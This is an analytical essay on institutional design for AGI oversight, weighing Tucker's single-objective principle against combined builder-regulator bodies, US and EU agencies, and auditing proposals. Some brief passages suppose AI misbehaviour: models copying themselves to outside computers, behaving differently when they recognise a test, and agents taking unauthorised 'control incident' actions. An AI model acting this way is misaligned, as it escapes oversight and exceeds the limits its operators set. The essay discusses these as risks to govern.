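A strict ranking can also give absurd results. If an agency had to minimise deaths before considering anything else, and could choose a fifth licensing policy besides the original four that approved nothing, it would choose that one, with no deaths and no designs. A limit of four deaths a year avoids this, but a policy with 4.1 deaths and 100 designs would still lose to the moderate policy, and officials would get no credit for cutting deaths from three to one. Central banks soften the problem by allowing themselves time to bring inflation back to target, but this gives some weight to jobs in the meantime, so it is no longer a strict ranking. The better defence is that everyone can see a limit in a law, unlike the weight that an official privately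 gives to safety, and the legislature can move the limit if the results look foolish.

Economists also object that a narrow mandate hides costs. A safety-only regulator may block useful aircraft, and the loss will not appear among its failures. *Narrow Mandate*, a theoretical paper, examines why governments tell agencies to disregard wider effects when conventional economics would have them count everything. It argues that political or institutional constraints can make a narrow mandate the best choice despite its limitations. Tucker's rules help a little, because they forbid an agency to restrict people's freedoms more than its goal requires and make it publish data that outsiders can use to check its estimates of costs and benefits. They still allow a rule that is necessary for the goal but too costly. The legislature has to consider that when it sets the limit, and it may fail to. A combined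 agency does make the trade-off, but often where outsiders cannot see it.

Many lawyers would say that good procedure can make an agency with several goals legitimate. *Concerted Civic Administration* (Shane 2023) describes American government as a hybrid of institutions, some of which draw legitimacy from elections and others from public deliberation. On the deliberative view, an agency that consults the public, gives reasons and answers to the courts also has a claim to make trade-offs. Consultation brings in facts and objections that officials would miss. But regulated companies have the most money and the strongest motive to take part, and officials still decide what to do with the replies.

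Tucker thinks courts are necessary but cannot supply the missing democratic decision. A court can check that officials considered both goals and followed the right procedure, but it cannot enforce a ranking that the statute does not contain. In the Calvert Cliffs case, the judges made the AEC consider environmental harm but largely let the agency decide how much weight to give it. Judges who do choose a ranking become unelected policymakers. Tucker's example is American competition law, which in the 1970s moved from a broad concern with concentrated power to a narrower one with economic effects. Zingales points out that Congress never openly made that choice. Tucker would still have judges review an agency's decisions more strictly if the agency breaks his rules.

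Review by the legislature is a more promising remedy because legislators are elected. Balkinization (2022), a legal blog, reports that most British commentators who worry about rules made under delegated powers want stronger parliamentary scrutiny, but it does not assess how much difference that scrutiny makes. If Parliament really approved each important trade-off, an agency's unranked goals would matter much less. But the agency would lose its independence over those decisions, and Parliament would have to find time for questions it delegated partly because it lacked the time to deal with them.

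Tucker's argument depends on legislators willing to set clear goals and watch how officials pursue them. The American Interest doubts that they will. After the 2008 crisis Ron Paul, a Republican congressman, gathered 320 co-sponsors for a bill to audit the Fed. Congress ordered a version of the audit in 2010, but the campaign continued because some of its leaders wanted to abolish the Fed. Coyle added that polls put politicians among the people the public trusts least. Zingales replied that this distrust is a reason to leave controversial decisions to politicians, because voters can at least replace them.

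That reply explains who should decide but doesn't show that they will decide well. In Chicago Booth's *The Reluctant Central Banker*, a podcast interview, Tucker accepted a trade-off between welfare today and public acceptance of the system of government. Someone who cares mainly about results, and who expects a capable regulator to choose better than a careless legislature, can accept his account of legitimacy and still think it sacrifices too much welfare.

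## Would an AGI authority break the principle?

No government had created an AGI authority by the end of 2026. Several public bodies do parts of the job, though, and most of them already combine promotion with policing.

### The bodies that exist

The closest thing the United States has to an AI safety evaluator is a small office in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration opened it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards laboratory. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test commercial models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, but it would also strengthen American innovation and argue against foreign rules that burden American companies. By the autumn of 2026 it had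 a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of AI.

CAISI has no legal power over anyone. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the AI companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. Companies submit models for testing by agreement, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed such agreements by May 2026. That month the Commerce Department removed its description of the agreements from its website without saying why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The White House had already removed a new director, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after four days. His successor resigned within months. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI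 safety*, officials there have since been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The White House changed what the office did by controlling its staff and publications, without needing to change its mandate. Lutnick's wording would have allowed the office to publish every test result.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that it has to keep America ahead in AI and protect the public. Trump had promised the month before to "cherish it, help it, and watch over it". Scott Kupor, a vice chair, said the goal was to keep winning and to do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Neither man ranked the aims. The chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020,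 so Tucker was referring to him when complaining that the SEC's priorities could shift without a vote in Congress.

So far the force has little power. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. The force's report is to cover, among other subjects, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force's leaders warned companies not to report incidents late, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force will also not act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

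Emil Michael, another vice chair, will design the system through which companies report breaches and other problems. He is also the defence department's chief technology officer. In June Trump had ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster while making sure that the systems stay controllable, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Michael will therefore design the reporting system while working for a department that is under orders to adopt AI faster.

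The Justice Department has its own body that combines the two roles. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a group that coordinates the department's AI investigations and lawsuits and also advises on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". If the group asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges.

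The energy department is closer to being a builder-regulator. In November 2025 Trump ordered it to lead the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' computers and data to train AI models for science. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, joined the mission in August 2026, so it now helps to speed up AI as well as test it (NIST, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the energy department test the most advanced systems before companies could release them. It would also require the department to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

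Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Energy Department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety. This would move the testers from a department that promotes AI to one that builds it.

The European Commission has more power over private developers than any of these American bodies. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the EU's AI Act. It also finances the industry. It has paid for part of a project to build open European language models, and in 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. Its AI Office has separate units for enforcing the law and supporting innovation, but the same commissioners sit above both.

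| Body | Promotes AI | Polices AI | Builds AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes | Tests models, cannot give orders | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes | Advises, and is setting up incident reports | No |
| Justice Department task force | Advises on laws that favour innovation | Coordinates investigations and lawsuits | No |
| US energy department | Yes | Only under a proposed law | Yes, mainly for science |
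| European Commission | Yes | Can fine developers | Pays for models and computing centres |

An AGI authority would have the power both to build AI and to police other developers. The bodies that can punish companies do not build frontier systems, and the energy department, which does build AI, cannot yet stop others from building it.

### Two proposals

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its control, but takes no position on whether it should. The president might try to do this through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the supply of materials and make companies accept defence contracts, though lawyers dispute how far these powers extend. If the government bought up enough of the necessary computing power, private companies could not train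 the largest models, even without a law forbidding it.

Her project would have a board of technical experts, and Congress would give it binding legal power to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or letting a system act more freely. Before each stage the engineers would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe, as the Columbia board thought NASA's managers should have done. Work would stop when a model crossed a risk threshold, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. One team would estimate the chance of catastrophe and a different team would try to reduce it. Staff could register dissent through a representative who kept their names secret.

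The board would depend on the engineers to report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever *effective compute* grew by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework then called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would trigger six reports to the board under the doubling rule, three under the fourfold rule and two under the sixfold rule.

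She also wants the project to remain willing to abandon the race. If its researchers found that they could not control systems more capable than people, its leaders would turn to diplomacy with rival countries. It is unusual to ask this of an organization that builds a technology. The AEC, for example, never had to plan for the possibility that reactors were a bad idea.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the work among four institutions:

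- National regulators would require companies to report very large training runs, those above about 10²⁶ operations. Later they might have to approve such runs in advance and decide whether a company could release the model.
- An International AI Agency would check that countries' regulators met a common standard.
- A treaty would stop the sale of the most advanced chips to countries that failed the check.
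- The United States and its allies would train the largest models in a joint project with companies.

Belfield would separate the regulators from the joint project. But he gives the international agency a "dual mandate" to promote research and share its benefits while it monitors safeguards, much like the nuclear agency he takes as his model. As with that agency, promotion would help secure inspection, since countries would accept it partly to get chips.

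His plan assumes that better models will keep needing vastly more computing power. In that case only a handful of companies could afford to build them, and inspectors could find the data centres. He admits that the plan would be much less attractive if cheaper methods caught up.

The later stages of Belfield's plan would also weaken the separation, because the joint project would absorb the remaining private ones. A national regulator would oversee a single project that its own government had funded and wanted to succeed. The regulator would have no other developer to compare the project with, and no competitor would complain if it was too lenient.

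### The test, clause by clause

Tucker wrote his rules mostly with bodies like central banks in mind. Applying them to AGI requires inferring from their wording, and he might judge some clauses differently. It helps to ask first whether regulating AGI and building it would each, considered separately, be a suitable task for an independent agency.

| Tucker's condition | Regulating AGI | Building AGI |
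|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Partly: it can set limits on computing power or security, but not yet define "safe enough" | It can specify an ability, but hardly what the government should do with it |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | The possible cost is huge, but opinions are still forming | Unsettled |
| Politicians have trouble keeping to a policy | Yes | Little sign of it |
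| The tools work, and outside experts can judge their use | Refusing permission works within a country; experts are few | Many of the best judges would work for the project |
| Officials avoid big choices about values and about who gains | Difficult | Impossible |
| The legislature can oversee the work | Possible if it sees the findings | Difficult if most of the work is secret |
| Officials gain esteem from reaching the goal | Uncertain, because success is invisible | Yes, for finishing first |

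The commitment condition separates the two tasks most clearly. A politician who promises strict AI safety today will be tempted to relax it when a rival country announces a better model, and that kind of temptation justifies independence. Politicians are not similarly tempted to stop building AGI. Trump, Clayton and Kupor all want America to stay ahead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to the Financial Express. A legislature therefore has little reason to insulate whoever builds AGI from elected politicians.

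The condition about values is a problem for both tasks. Suppose a project could spend six more months testing a system. The delay would cut the chance of a disaster from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, but raise the chance that a rival finishes first from 30 per cent to 40 per cent. An official who thinks losing the race would be a tenth as bad as a disaster should wait, while one who thinks it would be half as bad should launch. They can agree on every estimate and still disagree, because the choice depends on whether losing the race is more or less than a fifth as bad as a disaster, which no engineer can measure.

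A single AGI authority with one board would break the single-objective principle if the law insulated the board from politicians. Its members would decide for themselves how to balance two unranked goals, with far more at stake than when the SEC weighs the interests of investors against those of companies raising money.

Tucker lets an independent agency have several missions only under certain conditions, and an AGI authority with two policy bodies would not meet all of them. The missions must be intrinsically connected, and building and regulating AGI are. Each mission must also face a commitment problem, and these two do not both face one. Finally, combining the missions must give materially better results, which depends here on how much evaluators learn from sharing an employer with the builders.

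The committees would be easy to arrange, with the overlapping membership that Tucker recommends, but the person in charge of both would be a problem. The Governor of the Bank of England has a reputation to protect in each of the Bank's missions, whereas the reputation of an AGI authority's head would rest mainly on AGI. Congress would have to fund the regulating committee directly and appoint its chair to keep it from depending on that person, the way NASA's safety staff depended on the programmes they checked. With its own money, chair and veto, the committee would be close to a separate agency.

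Having a project and a separate regulator comes closest to satisfying the rules, but only because the two bodies can have different relations with politicians. The project could be an ordinary agency like NASA, whose head the president can dismiss, so it could have several goals. The regulator could have one task and some insulation from politicians, if Congress found a goal for it that outsiders could check.

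Hastings-Woodhouse's design lies between the two-body authority and the separate regulator. Her board could stop the project, a power NASA's critics lacked. But she counts the board as part of the project's leadership, so it would share the credit if the project succeeded.

A builder-regulator therefore breaks Tucker's rules only if it is insulated from elected politicians. A president could run a project that built AGI and wrote its own safety rules without breaking the principle, because an elected politician would be answerable for it. But meeting the principle would not guarantee good safety rules. The president would face the temptations that independence is meant to remove, and officials would still neglect whatever their overseers could not see.

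### What evaluators learn from builders

Supporters of a combined authority have four serious arguments. The first rests on *tacit knowledge*, the part of a skill that people cannot fully write down. Engineers who train a model learn which strange results are harmless bugs and which are worth worrying about. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the related point that technical teams will be the first to know of a new danger. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues made much the same case for an inventive inspectorate.

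An AGI authority would also need to act quickly, because a model may become dangerous before its developers apply for a license. While still in training, a capable model might help an engineer misuse it, or might copy itself to outside computers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests basing fast warnings on a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

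Secrecy is another reason to limit the number of agencies. A model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, are enough to run it, and a thief could carry them on a few disks. She cites research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which found that without official help, companies might be unable to stop a determined government from stealing the weights. Every extra agency with access adds people who could leak or sell them.

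Finally, a second agency would compete with the project for the same small group of experts, and the project would have better computers. Money is also limited. Congress gives CAISI about $10 million a year, and a spending ceiling limited its House supporters to $20 million in a bill this summer.

Britain's AI Security Institute weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. The institute tests frontier models but builds none, and it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISSI, its American counterpart. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from CAISSI. The companies chose what to list, and they had given the British testers access. Still, money and access seem to account for much of what testers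 can find, and a body that builds no models can have both.

Most of the arguments for combining promotion and policing in one agency support putting evaluators close to the builders, with security clearances and direct access to someone who can stop the work. Evaluators and builders don't need the same boss for that. The NRC has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants for decades without running the plants. The shortage of experts is harder to address this way, because an engineer who works as a resident inspector is unavailable to the project.

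One argument against combining the two roles is that reviewers tend to share the designers' assumptions. Another is that, in a race, a builder who fears that a rival is three months behind has a reason to read each ambiguous test result as good news. Kupor says that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. That may be true, but an authority created partly for that reason would find it very hard to order a pause.

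This would be made worse because a project can measure its model's abilities every week, while safety tests are still crude. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the AP that testers used to check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that an authority in this position would neglect safety.

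### Safety first, without an agreed measure

A legislature could still try to rank safety above capability and let officials work out the rest. The FAA's experience suggests that the ranking would mean little unless someone defined when the safety goal was met. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish the document or its metrics. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed.

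A numerical limit like the one for rocket launches would be hard to enforce. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure. That is feasible, but at that rate a system that did a million tasks a day could still misbehave 1,000 times a day. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and a capable system might behave differently when it recognised a test. Nobody would want to measure the rate of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a system, by waiting for them to happen.

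Congress could instead rank things that officials can already measure. Computing power is the preferred measure because a regulator can check it before training starts. Belfield treats it as a stand-in for capabilities that developers often discover only afterwards. But a fixed limit on computing power goes out of date as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit.

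Counting small failures looks more promising. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises voluntary advice on handling incidents that CAISSI and two security agencies issued in October 2026. The advice defines both a near miss and a "control incident", which is a significant action that an AI agent takes without instructions and that breaks the limits its operator set. Aviation and Naval Reactors learned much of what they know from events like these. But an authority judged on keeping the count low would be tempted to report fewer incidents, and a rising count might only mean that staff had started to speak up. The numbers would be useful mainly if someone outside the authority collected them.

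The remaining option is for Congress to rank safety first through procedure. It could bar any training run above a set size until a body with no responsibility for the schedule has accepted a written case that the run is safe. If the body did not answer, work would stop. This would settle who must be convinced and what happens in case of doubt. But it would not give outsiders a goal to monitor, so it would not meet Tucker's test for an independent agency. The body would still decide how much evidence was enough, which is partly a judgement about values. Either an elected politician would have to appoint its members and answer for them, or Congress would have to give unelected officials more discretion than Tucker thinks legitimate.

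### Two agencies under one president

The separate regulator was the best of the three designs, but the Supreme Court has made it hard to build in the United States. In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" should license advanced AI, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress. Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the June 2026 ruling removed this option. Congress can still create such a body and give it a single task, but it probably cannot stop the president from dismissing its leaders if it has powers like those of the Federal Trade Commission.

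The same problem affects Hastings-Woodhouse's board, which she proposed nine months before the decision. A board that could halt a federal project would exercise executive power, so the president could probably fire its members at will. If they voted for a pause that he opposed, he could replace them and ask for another vote. The Court exempted the Federal Reserve because of its history, and a new AI regulator would have no such history.

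Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks the events of 2026 show what direct presidential control looks like. In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some contract terms, and a federal court blocked him. In June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Lutnick ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to them, which forced the company to withdraw them completely. By Anthropic's account, the order did not explain the security concern. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government had reasons to worry about models that could help hackers. He objects that it acted alone and without published standards, and seemed to single out one company.

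According to Transformer, the decision on Fable and Mythos resulted from a contest among the president's advisers, in which the testers at CAISSI had little influence. The advisers favoured different policies, but they were all trying to persuade the president. An AGI project in the energy department and a regulator in the Commerce Department would be in the same position, because their disputes would go to the White House. The president's legacy would also depend on the project.

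Separation would still do some good, because disputes between two agencies are harder to hide than disputes within one. To overrule a separate regulator, a president has to dismiss someone or issue an order, which journalists can report, whereas a manager inside a single agency can simply reassign an engineer. The NRC could not prevent Christopher Hanson's dismissal in 2025, but the public learned of it.

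Congress could also put an evaluator in its own branch of government. The head of the GAO, for example, serves for 15 years and does not answer to the president. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that such an official may not execute the laws, so a legislative AI evaluator could inspect a project and report on it but could not stop it. The board that watches the nuclear weapons plants has no veto either, but the evaluator would be better protected against dismissal. It would also need the kind of access that the energy department tried to restrict for the board in 2018.

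New York has another way to keep AI testing independent of the president. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the state has opened its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. No president can dismiss them, but they can study only what the companies have made public. A state would be even less likely to get access to a secret federal project.

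### Auditors for hire

Wilf-Townsend proposes giving part of the work to private auditors supervised by a federal agency. Auditors can pay staff more than the civil service does and change their methods without years of rulemaking, and a president could not summarily fire them. They would also give the public a second expert opinion when the government claimed that a model was safe enough to release or too dangerous.

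Lawmakers have begun to try this. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires developers of the most advanced models to have an outside audit every year. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire federally licensed auditors. Connecticut is testing a voluntary version. The six companies in the White House's voluntary AI accord of September 2026 have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

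Auditors have a conflict of interest too, because in most of these schemes the developer chooses and pays them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this arrangement. An auditor with six clients that pay equally loses a sixth of its income if one leaves after a bad report. The frontier AI industry is so small that the auditor could not easily replace that client, so the pressure to please clients would be stronger than in ordinary accounting.

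The best evidence comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Wilf-Townsend describes a study by the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues, who found that auditors hired by the factories they inspected regularly reported less pollution than there was. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common fund and checked their work more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. The auditors were still private, but the factories no longer had power over them. AI laws could copy all three changes, though the safety of a model is much harder to measure than smoke, and checking an auditor's work requires a known right answer.

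The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, so it has a reason to assess developers carefully. This works for accidents that an insurer can afford. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and a model has one chance in 1,000 each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's is only $10 million, because it goes bankrupt after the first $10 billion. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear reactors in 1957, and the government provided the insurance itself.

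Private auditing would suit a company better than a public AGI project. The project would choose which auditors received security clearances, and it could withdraw them. An insurer would have little to offer, since a government can pay for its own accidents or refuse to. The Aerospace Corporation shows that a government can pay for competent outside review of its own launches and listen to it. But the Air Force wanted its satellites to reach orbit, and a failed launch was obvious within minutes, whereas an AGI project might not find out for months that it had released an unsafe system.
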